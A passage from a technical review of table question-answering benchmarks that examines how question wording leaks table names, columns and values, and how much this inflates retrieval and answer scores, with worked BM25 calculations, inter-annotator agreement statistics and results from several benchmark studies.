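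Zou and colleagues began with more than 150,000 questions and removed vague and repetitive ones, leaving more than 80,000. They then joined questions about the same table with connecting words such as "AND" or "Furthermore", which produced 25,000. They stress that the original questions came from human annotators or from systems in actual use, and that no model generated them. But a question written by a person can still depend on the data if that person was looking at the table. Joining questions may make the table even easier to find, because a combined question contains more words that point to it.

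Questions from a closed benchmark often make no sense on their own. "Who hosted in 2008?" is clear to a reader looking at the Olympics table but too vague for a search over 60,000 tables. Decontextualisation fixes this by rewriting the question so that a reader can understand it without the table. Zou and colleagues did this by replacing vague references with explicit noun phrases and names. The Olympic question might become "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in 2008?", which someone who had never seen the table could ask.

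The table's title is an obvious source for the missing words. Adding a title such as "1987 reserve league results, northern division" to the question may identify one table in the whole collection. Many systems also search these titles. The system that Zou and colleagues built, for example, represents each table by its caption followed by its column headers. However, they paraphrased the captions of the split tables, mainly to stop pieces of the same table from looking too much alike, and this should also make exact matches with the questions less common.

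OTT-QA was similarly built from HybridQA, a benchmark that supplied all the relevant tables and passages. The questions were decontextualised, meaning rewritten to make sense without that material, for use with 400,000 tables and 5 million paragraphs. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as open retrieval over a large collection.

### Why benchmark makers accept the leak

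A question written from the data comes with its answer. Dong and colleagues could compute every reference answer by program, so anyone with the tables can reproduce them. A question from someone who has not seen the data takes much more work, because the benchmark's builders have to find the right table, decide what the asker meant and make sure that no other table supports a different answer. Starting from the data still does not prevent every error. NIST left two of the 200 questions from 1999 out of the final scores because the articles turned out to contain no answer.

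Real questions are also hard to get. Companies have logs from products such as Siri and Google Assistant, but rarely publish them because they contain private data and are commercially valuable. Researchers can instead have a person, called a wizard, simulate the system. De Vries and colleagues report that the careful studies of earlier decades mostly produced tens to hundreds of utterances, far too few to train a modern model. Crowd workers and synthetic questions made much larger datasets affordable.

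Removing the leak afterwards also costs money. LAKEQA is a benchmark of 1,007 tasks over about 40 million files from Wikipedia and the US government's open-data site. Its annotators started with a document, turned a fact from it into a question and looked for more documents to extend the question. They then rewrote the combined question to remove anything that identified a file. For example, a reference to `vadir-incidents` became "violent incidents in New York City public schools". Wang and colleagues employed nine annotators, five of them doctoral students, and at least four people reviewed each task.

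That effort removed the most obvious clues, but some overlap can remain because the annotators took the replacement descriptions from the documents' metadata. VADIR, for example, stands for Violent and Disruptive Incident Reporting, so a search for "violent incidents" could still match the full name. The available files also influenced what the annotators asked. One task is to find which elementary school in or around a Brooklyn neighbourhood had the fewest violent incidents, counting only schools with an average class size of at most ten between 2008 and 2011. That limit combined with those years looks like something an annotator found in the records, although a parent might well want to know about class sizes and violence.

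A question can have a checkable answer without being written from the data. In the 2000 round of TREC and in Natural Questions, people asked the questions first and assessors looked for the answers afterwards. This order probably takes more work with tables than with text, because an assessor may have to search thousands of tables and write a query before knowing whether a question has an answer. The larger and less familiar the collection, the more work a benchmark maker saves by starting from a table. In these collections, a name leaked into the question also most reduces the searching a system has to do.

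## How common are data-privileged questions?

Gomm and colleagues counted privileged questions for their 2025 study and again for the 2026 review. The share ranges from none of the sampled questions in one benchmark to 85% in another. The vocabulary of the tables and the type of question seem to matter more than whether the question writers could see the table, which doesn't explain this range.

### Two surveys with the same judge

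For the 2025 study, Gomm and colleagues used 15 benchmarks: ten for table question answering, two for text-to-SQL (Spider and BIRD) and three for data analysis (DA-Code, KramaBench and InfiAgent-DABench). They drew 500 questions at random from each, except KramaBench, which has only 104, and InfiAgent-DABench, which has only 257.

A language model judge, GPT-5 mini, checked each question separately, without the table, for structural, value and container references. Because a model's output can change between runs, the judge classified every question five times, and a label needed at least three votes. A question counted as privileged if it had any of these references.

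In 2026, Gomm and colleagues applied the same prompts and model to 18 of the 23 benchmarks in their review. They could not access the questions in two others, TACO and DA-Dataset. They also left out ARCADE and ConDABench, where requests come in several steps, and BLADE, which has multiple-choice items about code. Nine of the 18 were also in the first survey, so the second is more of an extension than an independent confirmation.

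The review gives these examples from the two ends of the range:

| Benchmark | Source of the tables | Average words per question | Questions judged | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPBench | Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets | 108.8 | 500 of 779 | 85.0% |
| DABstep | Financial data files | 22.4 | All 450 | 78.4% |
| InfiAgent-DABench | GitHub, a site for sharing code | 27.4 | All 257 | 70.0% |
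| FeTaQA | Wikipedia | 13.2 | 500 of 10,330 | 0.4% |
| NQ-Tables | Wikipedia | 8.9 | 500 of 11,628 | 0.0% |

TOPBench contains requests for predictions, each set within a description of a situation. DABstep's questions require several steps of analysis that build on one another. FeTaQA requires answers in full sentences, and NQ-Tables consists of the Google searches that Herzig and colleagues used for their retrieval experiments.

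Sampling error hardly matters for differences this large. The judge read every question in DABstep and InfiAgent-DABench, so those shares have no sampling error. FeTaQA's 0.4% is two questions out of 500. For NQ-Tables, the judge found no data-privileged questions in a sample of 500, so the true share is unlikely to be above about 0.6%, at least by this judge's standards.

The individual shares are informative, but their average would mostly reflect how many benchmarks of each kind the review includes, not how common privileged questions are. Gomm and colleagues chose most of the benchmarks with a points system that rewards an open setting, a wide range of analyses and varied forms of output. The last two criteria favour data-analysis benchmarks, which have the high shares. FeTaQA and NQ-Tables scored too low to qualify and were included only because they are so widely used. The selection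 also excludes benchmarks in other languages and draws mainly on 18 publication venues.

### How reliable is the judge?

To check the judge in 2025, Gomm and colleagues had two data-science experts label 145 questions separately, under the same rules. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rate. Suppose each flags 30% of the questions. By chance, both would flag 9% and both would pass 49%, so pₑ is 0.58. If they actually agree on 89% of the questions, kappa is (0.89 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

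The correction matters because some kinds of reference are rare. If one question in twenty mentions a file, two people who each flag one question in twenty at random will still agree about 90% of the time.

In the 2026 review, Gomm and colleagues repeated the check with one expert and 168 questions. The table shows the agreement between the two experts in 2025 and between the judge and the expert in 2026. The last column gives the number of disagreements in 2026, calculated from the reported percentages.

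| Form of reference | Two experts, 2025 (κ) | Judge and expert, 2026 (κ) | Disagreements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.508 | 0.606 | 20 of 168 |
| Value | 0.337 | 0.585 | 15 of 168 |
| Container | 0.728 | 0.760 | 9 of 168 |
| Any of the three | 0.531 | 0.747 | 18 of 168 |

On the common scale that the review uses, the experts' agreement in 2025 was moderate at 0.531 and only fair at 0.337. The two experts were specialists and had detailed written rules, so the low figures suggest that the concept itself is blurry, especially for values. This fits the difficult cases in the definition, such as an order number that a customer knows from an email.

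On whether a question was privileged at all, the judge's agreement with the two experts was 0.704 and 0.600, higher than the experts' agreement with each other. From results like this, Gomm and colleagues conclude that the judge performs "at or above human level" and that it agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other on every form of reference. The second claim doesn't fully hold for container references, where the judge's agreement with one expert was 0.664, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.728.

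The first claim is also stronger than the evidence. If one expert is strict, the other lenient and the judge in between, the judge will agree with each expert more than they agree with each other, but this would not make it more accurate than either. On value references, the experts gave the same label to about 68% of the questions, while the judge matched the first expert on 69% and the second on 90%. If the team had told the judge to follow the first expert's idea of a privileged value, the shares might have been quite different.

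None of this overturns the overall pattern. In the 2026 check, the judge and the expert disagreed on 18 of 168 questions, or 11%. Even if the judge had been wrong in all 18 cases and always in the same direction, an error of that size would be far too small to explain a gap between 0.4% and 70%. However, 168 questions across 18 benchmarks is only about nine per benchmark. The disagreements could be concentrated in a few benchmarks, and nine questions are too few to check whether DABstep's share, for example, should be 78% or 60%.

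The combined shares are more dependable than any breakdown by form. In the table, the judge and the expert disagreed 44 times on individual forms of reference but only 18 times on whether the question was privileged. They must often have agreed that a question was privileged but disagreed about which form of reference it contained. For instance, one might see a copied column name in "event message type" and the other a reference to the data file behind it.

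NQ-Tables provides another check on whether the judge flags innocent questions. The people who typed its questions into Google could hardly have copied a table's headers, and the judge flagged none of these questions. But they are short and mostly ask for a single fact, so the result doesn't show that the judge can tell a doctor's jargon from a copied header in a long technical request.

### How the counting rules move the shares

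Flagging a question for even a single reference raises the shares. A passing mention of "the dataset" counts as much as three copied column names, although it would barely help a system choose among 4,000 tables. If many of the flagged questions in a data-analysis benchmark contain only a phrase like "in the dataset", the share overstates how much useful information their wording reveals.

The judge's prompt pushes in the same direction. It tells the model to be sensitive to anything that sounds like "computer-speak", so the model will probably flag more borderline terms than it would if it had to be sure a term came from a header.

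The shares are also higher because Gomm and colleagues count obscure values, such as the sprinter's time of 9.91 seconds, as privileged in the 2026 review. Their 2025 description of this step is confusing and could be read as counting such values as data-independent, but they write in the review that they used the earlier method unchanged, so the later description is the better guide. The choice can't have mattered much for the two Wikipedia benchmarks, where it affects at most two questions. It could matter more for TOPBench, whose long descriptions could contain many such values.

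The exemptions for professional jargon and for public names and dates lower the shares. Most importantly, an ordinary word such as "year" passes even if the writer copied it from a header, because a judge cannot tell where it came from.

The five votes make the labels more stable, but they don't correct a bias in either direction. If the model's standard for a natural question about medical records is wrong, the same error will probably appear in most of the five runs.

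Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos released the code, prompts and data for the first survey (*Classifications of open-domain queries for tabular data analysis*, 2025), so other researchers can test how much these choices matter. They could fairly easily recount the shares without obscure values or without container references, or repeat the whole survey with a stronger model.

### Why does FeTaQA have almost none?

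Writing questions from the data does not seem to explain the high shares by itself. Gomm and colleagues list FeTaQA, along with OTT-QA and DA-Code, among the benchmarks whose questions annotators built around specific tables. If looking at a table were enough to produce privileged wording, FeTaQA should have a great deal of it.

A likely reason that it doesn't is the vocabulary of Wikipedia tables. They are written for readers, so the headers are usually ordinary words and the cells mostly contain public facts. The extract about the Summer Olympics has the headers Country, City, Year and Nations. An annotator looking at it could write "How many nations took part when Athens hosted in 2004?" The question contains one of the headers and two stored values, but anybody interested in the Olympics might ask it, and it doesn't violate the rules. To violate them, the annotator would have to ask something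 odd, such as which Games had 201 nations.

Almost any word that an annotator copied from the city's pollution sensor table, such as `no2_ugm3` or `borough_cd`, would reveal that they had seen the data. Annotators who borrowed words from every table equally often would therefore produce a low share of data-privileged questions on Wikipedia and a high share on the sensor data.

The comparison with NQ-Tables supports this explanation. The share is 0.4% for FeTaQA, whose annotators had seen the tables, and 0.0% for NQ-Tables, whose question writers had not. The judge can therefore barely distinguish the two kinds of question on Wikipedia tables. This is reasonable if the aim is to find wording that no outsider would use, but a low share does not prove that seeing the table had no effect on the questions. FeTaQA's questions may still repeat words from their tables more often than an outsider's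 questions would, and this would help a search system that matches words, whether or not the wording sounds natural.

Question length can explain only part of the gap, although longer questions do have more opportunities to include a privileged term. If every word had the same chance of being privileged, that chance would have to be about 4% for 70% of 27.4-word questions, the average length in InfiAgent-DABench, to contain at least one privileged word. At FeTaQA's average of 13.2 words, 44% of questions would then be privileged, but the actual share is about a hundredth of that.

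The type of question is a more serious alternative explanation. FeTaQA and NQ-Tables mostly ask for facts or simple comparisons. The asker names a person, place or event, and the question word largely indicates which column is needed. For example, "Who won in 1998?" points to a column of winners without naming it. A question about the correlation between two quantities has to name both somehow. If the benchmark compares the answer with a single gold number, the writer has a strong reason to use the exact column names, so that nobody computes the correlation for the wrong pair.

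Prediction questions may be the extreme case. An invented TOPBench-style question might ask whether a telephone customer will cancel, given their age, contract type, monthly charge and number of complaints. The question has to describe the customer in terms that a predictive model can use, and those terms are the columns of the training data. A writer could phrase them naturally, but would have to do so for every detail, because one slip would make the question privileged.

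The five shares aren't enough to separate the effect of vocabulary from that of question type, because the benchmarks with everyday headers contain fact lookups and those with technical files contain statistical questions. Vocabulary probably explains why the FeTaQA share is almost zero and not merely low, since the rules allow nearly everything in a typical Wikipedia table. Question type may well explain part of the 70–85% at the high end. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the same annotators write both lookups and correlations, for tables with plain headers and for copies with coded headers. If vocabulary is the main cause, changing the headers should change the share a lot even for simple lookups.

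### From a share of questions to a distorted score

A share of 85% sounds alarming, but it doesn't show how much a score is inflated. That also depends on how much the wording helps. If q is the share of privileged questions and W is the wording effect averaged over those questions, then replacing all of them with data-independent versions would lower the benchmark's score by

q × W

For InfiAgent-DABench, q is 0.70. If the privileged wording added 20 percentage points, the score would overstate performance on data-independent questions by 14 points. If it added 2 points, the score would be only 1.4 points too high, which hardly anyone would notice. A benchmark with a q of 0.20 and a large wording effect could easily be more misleading than InfiAgent-DABench with a small one.

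How much a question's wording helps depends on what the system has to do. DABstep has 450 questions but only three tables, so a leaked name can save a system very little searching, though it may still help the system choose the right column. If a system had to search a city's 4,000 tables to answer the same questions, 78.4% of them would still be privileged, but their wording could help far more.

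Gomm and colleagues also acknowledge in the review that many of these benchmarks were never presented as representing the open setting. InfiAgent-DABench, for example, tests whether an agent can analyse a file it has been given. A high share of data-privileged questions is therefore a reason for caution when reusing a benchmark to judge open systems, but not necessarily a fault in its original design.

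Of the five benchmarks in the table of shares, only NQ-Tables requires a search, and it has no privileged questions. The review includes six benchmarks that require a search. Four of them take their tables entirely from Wikipedia, where there are few privileged questions for the judge to find, and a fifth combines tables from Spider and a Wikipedia benchmark. The sixth, TACO, takes its tables from government open-data sites. It is closest to the case of the resident who wants to know about the air, but it is one of the two benchmarks whose questions Gomm and colleagues could not obtain.

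## How much easier does it become to find the right table?

A name leaked into a question can lead a system straight to the right table. How much it helps depends on how many other tables contain the same name and on whether the system searches by shared words, vectors or both.

### What one column name is worth in a keyword search

BM25, the standard keyword method, treats a table as a text made up of its title, header and cells. Each word of the question that occurs in this text adds to the table's score. The contribution of a word w is

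idf(w) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/L̄))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the table, L is the table's length and L̄ is the average length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. For a table of average length, everything after idf(w) comes to 1 if the word occurs once, and it stays below 2.2 even if the word occurs hundreds of times.

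The first factor, idf(w), is the inverse document frequency, which is high for rare words. If n of the N tables contain the word, a common version is

idf(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In the invented city, N is 4,000. Suppose only two tables, the sensor readings for January and February 2026, have a column called `no2_ugm3`. The column name then has a weight of ln(1 + 3,998.5/2.5), or about 7.4. If 300 tables contain "borough", its weight is only about 2.6. If "nitrogen" and "dioxide" each occur in 12 tables, including the annual summary for 2024, each word has a weight of about 5.8.

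The table below compares the resident's question with a version that differs only in the pollutant's name. The scores count only the words for the borough and the pollutant, each once per table.

| Name of the pollutant in the question | Score of the January sensor readings | Score of the 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| nitrogen dioxide | 0 | 14.1 |
| `no2_ugm3` | 7.4 | 2.6 |

With the plain wording, the right table scores zero, assuming the search program keeps `borough_cd` in one piece. If the program splits names at the underscore, "borough" matches and the right table scores 2.6, which is still far too low. With the column name, the right table beats every table that matches only on "borough", even one that repeats the word in every row, because such a table can score at most 2.6 × 2.2, or about 5.7.

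One leaked name doesn't always put the right table first. The February readings also score 7.4, so the search would rank both months near the top but might put the wrong one first. A wrong table could also rank first by matching three words that are more common, such as "highest" and "average", which at 2.6 each would add up to 7.8. Some leaked names barely help. If 3,000 of the 4,000 tables have a column called `id`, that name has a weight of about 0.3.

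Rare names get more weight as the collection grows. LakeQA, the benchmark whose annotators replaced file names with descriptions, has about 40 million files. A name that occurs in two of them has a weight of 16.6, while a word as common as "borough", which occurs in 7.5% of the files, still has a weight of 2.6.

### Embeddings are less literal

An embedding-based retriever turns the question and each table into vectors, or long lists of numbers, usually with one trained model for questions and another for tables. A table's score is the inner product of its vector and the question's. Researchers train the models on questions paired with their gold tables so that each question scores higher with its own table than with others. The retriever can match "nitrogen dioxide" to a header containing `no2`, even though they share no word, if its training texts linked the two.

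The drawback is that a vector can fail to preserve exact names. *LakeQuest* (Solodko, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes a collection of more than a million descriptions of AI models and datasets, gives an example. One question named a model, Matter-0.1-7B, and asked about its prompt format and the special markers it uses for calling functions. The embedding search returned descriptions of other models that can call functions, but not the description of Matter-0.1-7B. GPT-5 then answered incorrectly with a more common set of markers. BM25 would probably have done better, since the model's name must be rare in the collection.

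The model's name is public, so this question isn't data-privileged, but a leaked column name could get lost in the same way. The wording effect can therefore be large for a keyword search and small for an embedding search over the same tables. The effect is harder to predict for systems that combine several searches. RADAR, a data-analysis system that Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fail Loudly*, runs BM25 separately on different kinds of information about each file, including its name, its columns and values, and its description. A file in position r of a ranking receives 1/(κ + r) points, where κ is a constant, and the system adds up each file's points across the rankings. A leaked column name could put the right file at the top of one ranking even if the others missed it.

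### Open-WikiTable: a jump with two causes

The best-known measurements of how question wording affects table search are from 2023, so the retrievers are old, but the experiment is still instructive. Kweon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Open-WikiTable*, adapted questions from two closed benchmarks, WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL, for a search over 24,680 Wikipedia tables. The result has 67,023 questions, which went through three stages:

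1. The original question, written for a known table.
2. A decontextualised version, to which a language model had added the table's description (its page title, section title and caption).
3. A paraphrase, which the team made by translating the second version into German and back.

For example, the first version of one question asked how many stories the Torre Reforma building has. The second added that the building appeared under "Under construction" in the list of tallest buildings in Mexico. The third changed "stories" to "floors" and smoothed the grammar.

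Kweon and colleagues tested BM25 and two trained retrievers. One trained retriever used BERT, a 2018 language model, for both questions and tables, and the other used TAPAS, a version of BERT designed for tables, for the tables. The results below give the share of validation questions for which each retriever found the gold table among its top five.

| Retriever | Original | With description | Paraphrased |
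|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.6% | 45.5% | 42.2% |
| BERT | 25.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| BERT with TAPAS | 19.4% | 88.2% | 84.0% |

The jump from 6.6% to 45.5% can't be attributed to privileged wording alone, because some of the added descriptions supply information that anyone asking the question would have to give. One original question asks which position had "fewer rounds than 3, and an overall of less than 48", and the added description says that this is about the Jacksonville Jaguars' 2007 draft. A football fan who wanted to know would have mentioned the team and the year without seeing the table.

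Other descriptions come much closer to leaking the table's identity. A question about median household income identifies a place by its population of 2,188 and, after the second stage, as one of the "Ohio locations ranked by per capita income". Someone interested in an Ohio town would give its name, and probably wouldn't know that Wikipedia ranks it by per capita income, let alone use most of the page's title. Another question refers to the "Shopping section" of a list of television channels in Italy.

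The questions also match their tables more closely than they would in practice. Kweon and colleagues included the descriptions in the text that the retrievers searched, and they had rewritten 6,609 of them so that no two tables shared one. A question from the second stage therefore contains a nearly unique label for its table. Separating the two causes would require another version of the questions that gave the same facts in an outsider's words, such as "the Jaguars' picks in 2007".

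The original questions already contain column names and stored values, and many of WikiSQL's came from SQL templates. Yet the first column shows that BM25 found the right table in its top five for only one of these questions in fifteen. This is probably because "position", "round" and "overall" occur in a great many sports tables, the same problem that makes `id` worthless in the city's collection. Copied column names seem to help little in finding a table when they are ordinary words and the question doesn't name its subject.

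### Why the paraphrase changed so little

Kweon and colleagues paraphrased the questions because the second version made the search too easy. The paraphrase lowered the top-five score by 3.3 percentage points for BM25, 2.1 for BERT and 4.2 for the retriever with TAPAS. They conclude that BM25's score fell the most and that the trained retrievers handled varied language better. That holds for the top ten and top twenty, but in the top five the score fell more for the retriever with TAPAS than for BM25.

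These drops are a poor estimate of the wording effect because most of the shared words remained after translation. Kweon and colleagues measured the overlap between questions and tables with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words and short phrases. It fell by about a tenth, from 0.0728 to 0.0656. They also required the second version to keep every column name and value from the original, and they rejected paraphrases that lost any of the added information during manual review. Translating through German could change "stories" to "floors", but it wasn't meant to remove the title of a Wikipedia list.

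Part of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed a question's meaning, rather than from the plainer wording. In a manual check of 10,000 questions, 7.9% failed, and the paraphrase had changed the meaning in about 15% of those failures, or roughly 1.2% of the questions checked. That is not negligible next to a drop of 2 to 4 points. In one case, translation turned a question about a swimming score into one about a pool with an "indoor stretch". The team removed such failures from the test set but not from the validation set, which they used for these retrieval results.

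Open-WikiTable shows only that the effect of privileged wording on BM25 is somewhere between 3 and 39 points. The first step raised BM25's score by 39 points, but much of that gain came from information that any asker must give. The second step lowered the score by 3 points but left most of the privileged wording in place.

### The same contrast in text

Text question answering allows a cleaner comparison because some of its benchmarks use questions from people who had not seen the evidence. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, compared BM25 with a trained retriever on five datasets. BM25 was good enough on datasets whose question writers already knew the answer, but the trained retriever raised answer accuracy by up to 19 points when people were looking for an answer they didn't have.

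Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia and counted how often at least one of the top 20 contained the answer:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.1% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Trained retriever | 78.4% | 79.4% | 63.2% |

The trained retriever beats BM25 by 19 points on Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, but trails it by more than 5 on SQuAD, whose writers had the passage in front of them. Karpukhin and colleagues give two reasons for the SQuAD result. The writers reused many words from the passage, which helps BM25, and their questions cover only about 500 Wikipedia articles, which makes the training examples very lopsided. The second reason has nothing to do with wording, but it can only explain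 why the trained retriever did badly, not why BM25 did better on SQuAD than on Natural Questions.

Trivia enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's questions knowing the answers but without seeing the passages that researchers later matched to the questions. The trained retriever from 2020 clearly beats BM25 on this dataset. This suggests that BM25 benefits mainly when question writers have seen the evidence, and less when they only know the answer. The comparison isn't perfect, since the three datasets also differ in subject and difficulty.

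Whether BM25 wins is not a reliable sign of privileged wording, as the results for tables show. On Open-WikiTable's decontextualised questions, which contain the tables' own titles, the BERT retriever beats BM25 by 46 points. A likely explanation is that the retriever was trained on 53,819 questions made in the same way, so it too could learn to exploit the leak by treating part of the question as a title.

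### Being handed the table

Benchmark makers can also remove the search by supplying the table, as they did for 9 of the 23 benchmarks in the 2026 review by Gomm and colleagues. This is a stronger privilege than any wording of the question, and its effect is easier to measure because researchers can run the same system on the same questions with and without the search.

The difference also limits how much leaked wording can help. If a leaked name did nothing except make the table easier to find, it could not raise the score above what the system achieves with the right table already in hand. (A leaked name may also help the system choose the right column, which is a separate effect.)

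On some benchmarks, this limit leaves almost no room for improvement. In *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026), a system that selected the tables it needed from BIRD's databases averaged an F1 score of 95.8%. F1 combines the share of selected tables that were right with the share of right tables that were selected. BIRD's databases are small and tidy, so even a table name in the question could hardly improve the selection.

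### KramaBench: a small gain from perfect retrieval

*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 104 data-science tasks over 1,764 files from six fields. Lai and colleagues ran systems once with all the files for a task's field and once with only the gold files. With all the files, the best system, an open-source research agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 55.8%. With only the gold files, the best score was 62%. Supplying only the gold files added between 0 and 7 points across the systems tested, and Lai and colleagues conclude that retrieval is a problem but not the main one.

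The newest scores are much higher, but the difference between finding the files and receiving them is as small as before. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR scores 72.3% when it has to find the files and 74.7% when it receives them. In the same tests by Yan and colleagues, the strongest competing systems reach 53.2% and 58.0%.

These gains look less surprising once one counts the files. A system searches only the files of the task's own field, and the fields differ enormously:

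| Field | Tasks | Files to search |
|---|---|---|
| Archaeology | 12 | 5 |
| Biomedicine | 9 | 7 |
| Wildfire | 21 | 23 |
| Environment | 20 | 37 |
| Law | 30 | 136 |
| Astronomy | 12 | 1,556 |

For 62 of the 104 tasks, the system chooses from at most 37 files. In archaeology, which has only five files, an agent could open them all. KramaBench's overall score is therefore a poor measure of how much search would matter to a resident facing 4,000 tables. The astronomy tasks are the closest comparison.

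### LakeQA: a larger collection and a larger gain

Wijaya, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *SANA*, which tests the same two models on KramaBench and LakeQA. They used 83 of KramaBench's tasks, leaving out those that need 20 or more files, and pooled all 1,764 files into one collection. They used a subset of 135 LakeQA tasks, with the full 40 million files to search.

They varied the search in four steps. The first two were BM25 and a hybrid of keyword and embedding search. The third was an "ideal" search tool, which could return only gold files, though the agent still had to decide what to search for and when. In the fourth, the agent started with the gold files and did not need to search. The table gives the share of correct answers.

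| Search | LakeQA, GPT-5.4 nano | LakeQA, GPT-5 mini | KramaBench, GPT-5.4 nano | KramaBench, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.0% | 63.0% | 85.5% | 84.3% |
| Hybrid | 26.7% | 61.5% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Ideal search | 37.0% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| Gold files supplied | 51.8% | 77.0% | 91.6% | 92.8% |

On KramaBench, replacing BM25 with the gold files adds 6 to 8 points, about the same as in the original study. On LakeQA, it adds 14 points for GPT-5 mini and 29 points, or 39 tasks, for the weaker GPT-5.4 nano. Small differences mean little, since a single task is worth 0.7 points on LakeQA and 1.2 on KramaBench.

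The weaker model scores another 15 points higher when it doesn't have to search at all than when it uses a search tool that never returns a wrong file. GPT-5 mini gains almost nothing from the same change. Wijaya and colleagues infer that weaker models also have trouble formulating searches and sticking to the right sources. If so, leaked names should help weaker models more, because they can search for the name instead of thinking of a good query.

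Much of the benefit of ideal search probably came from having no irrelevant files in the results. GPT-5 mini's score rose by 13 points with the ideal tool, although the share of gold files its searches returned rose only from 56.5% with BM25 to 60.2%. A leaked name could help in the same way, by making it obvious which of ten results is the right one.

The absolute scores in this experiment are higher than a real user would see. In every run in the table, Wijaya and colleagues gave the agent a correct plan, and the analysis tool returned the recorded answer when the agent opened a gold file for the right purpose. With ordinary analysis, a system would sometimes find the right file and then compute the wrong thing, so better search would probably raise the final score by less. They did remove dataset names from the plan, because the names would have given away what to search for. For instance,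 they replaced `nypd_crimes` with a description of crime reports from the New York police.

### When is a table found?

The original LakeQA study has no runs with the gold files supplied, but Wang and colleagues recorded how many of the gold documents each agent found and opened. On the full set of 1,007 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 32.9% of the answers exactly right. Its searches returned 42% of the gold documents, but it opened only 13%. GPT-5.2's searches returned 39%, and it opened 6%. A measure of retrieval alone would count every gold document in the search results as a success, although the agents never opened most of them.

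On the smaller set of 135 tasks, the two models failed at different points:

| Outcome | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24 | 45 |
| No required dataset in the search results | 31 | 20 |
| Required dataset in the results, but none opened | 56 | 19 |
| Required dataset downloaded, but not examined | 4 | 2 |
| Required dataset examined, but wrong answer | 20 | 49 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that search and exploration are the main bottleneck. This is clearly right for GPT-5.2, but more than half of Sonnet's failures occurred after it had examined a required dataset. Some of those 49 failures may also be due to documents that Sonnet never found, because the tasks need nearly 15 documents on average and examining one of them was enough to put a failure in this group.

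The search tools can make more difference than the wording or the model. In the original study, GPT-5 mini solved 3 of the 135 tasks, or about 2%. It solved 56% in the most basic setup that Wijaya and colleagues tried, which used BM25, ordinary analysis and no help with planning. Their search tool showed a description and a preview of each file, and their system summarised long sessions and nudged the agent when it kept repeating itself. The effect of wording measured in one setup may therefore not hold in another, even with the same model and questions.

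### LakeQuest: the answer depends on the subject

LakeQuest covers three collections: descriptions of AI models and datasets, records and policies of a simulated bank, and tables and research texts about drugs. Solodko and colleagues tested GPT-5 with search, then gave it the gold evidence mixed with irrelevant material.

| Collection | With search, by type of question | Gold evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
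| AI models and datasets | 12–38% | 98.75% |
| Bank | 30–88% | 75% |
| Drugs | 44–99% | 62.5% |

For the AI collection, almost all the difficulty is in finding the evidence. A typical question asks for a fact from a particular model's description, and GPT-5 hardly ever fails when given that description. On drug questions, GPT-5 often fails even when it has the evidence. For example, one question asked which reference mentions lorazepam and whether it has an ISBN. GPT-5 received the table with the right row, along with four irrelevant tables, and replied that there was no such reference.

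Only the first of these gaps is large enough to trust. The runs aren't comparable, because the searching systems worked in several steps and could query the tables, while the supplied evidence went to the model as a fixed bundle. That difference could explain why, for drugs, several types of question have higher scores with search than the average with the evidence supplied. Solodko and colleagues also don't report how many questions they used for the second test. Each percentage in the last column is the average of two scores, one for direct answers and one for answers with reasoning. Those scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a sample of only 40 questions per collection.

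### A small gap can hide a leak

Perfect retrieval adds only a few points on KramaBench, but this doesn't show that privileged wording matters little for search, because some of the questions used to measure search may already contain helpful names. One KramaBench task begins "According to the Consumer Sentinel Network" and asks for the total amount lost to fraud in 2024. An expert on fraud would know this source, but most people would just ask how much money Americans lost. The name should make the right files easy to pick out from the 136 in the legal collection.

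If a benchmark maker reworded such questions in an outsider's terms, the score with search would probably fall, while the score with the gold files supplied would change less. The increase in the gap between the two scores would show how much the original wording had helped. LakeQA's annotators removed identifying names, so its larger gap may come partly from plainer questions and partly from searching 40 million files instead of 1,764. The experiments above can't separate these two causes, because none runs the same questions in both wordings, with and without search.

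## How much easier does it become to pick the right columns and values?

A system that has found the right table still has to work out which columns and stored values the question refers to. In 2021, text-to-SQL systems lost 20 to 30 percentage points on this task when researchers replaced the column names in the questions with synonyms. Newer models seem to lose less, but there is less evidence on them, and it is less direct.

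### Matching a name and understanding it

Suppose the system already has the city's sensor readings for January 2026, and the resident asks about a single borough, here called Northgate:

> What was the average nitrogen dioxide level in Northgate in January 2026?

Someone looking at the table might ask instead:

> What is the mean no2_ugm3 where borough_cd is 07?

The second question is almost SQL already. A program can compare its words with the column names, find `no2_ugm3` and `borough_cd`, read 07 as the value of the second column and translate "mean" into AVG:

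```
SELECT AVG(no2_ugm3)
FROM aq_sensor_hourly_2026_01
WHERE borough_cd = '07'
```

None of this takes any knowledge of air pollution. The program would do just as well if the columns were called `x17` and `k3`, provided the question used those names too.

With the resident's wording, schema linking takes several steps:

1. Decide which words refer to something in the database. "Nitrogen dioxide" and "Northgate" do. "Average" is a calculation, and "January 2026" needs no condition because the table covers only that month.
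2. Find the column for nitrogen dioxide. Its chemical formula is NO₂, so `no2_ugm3` fits.
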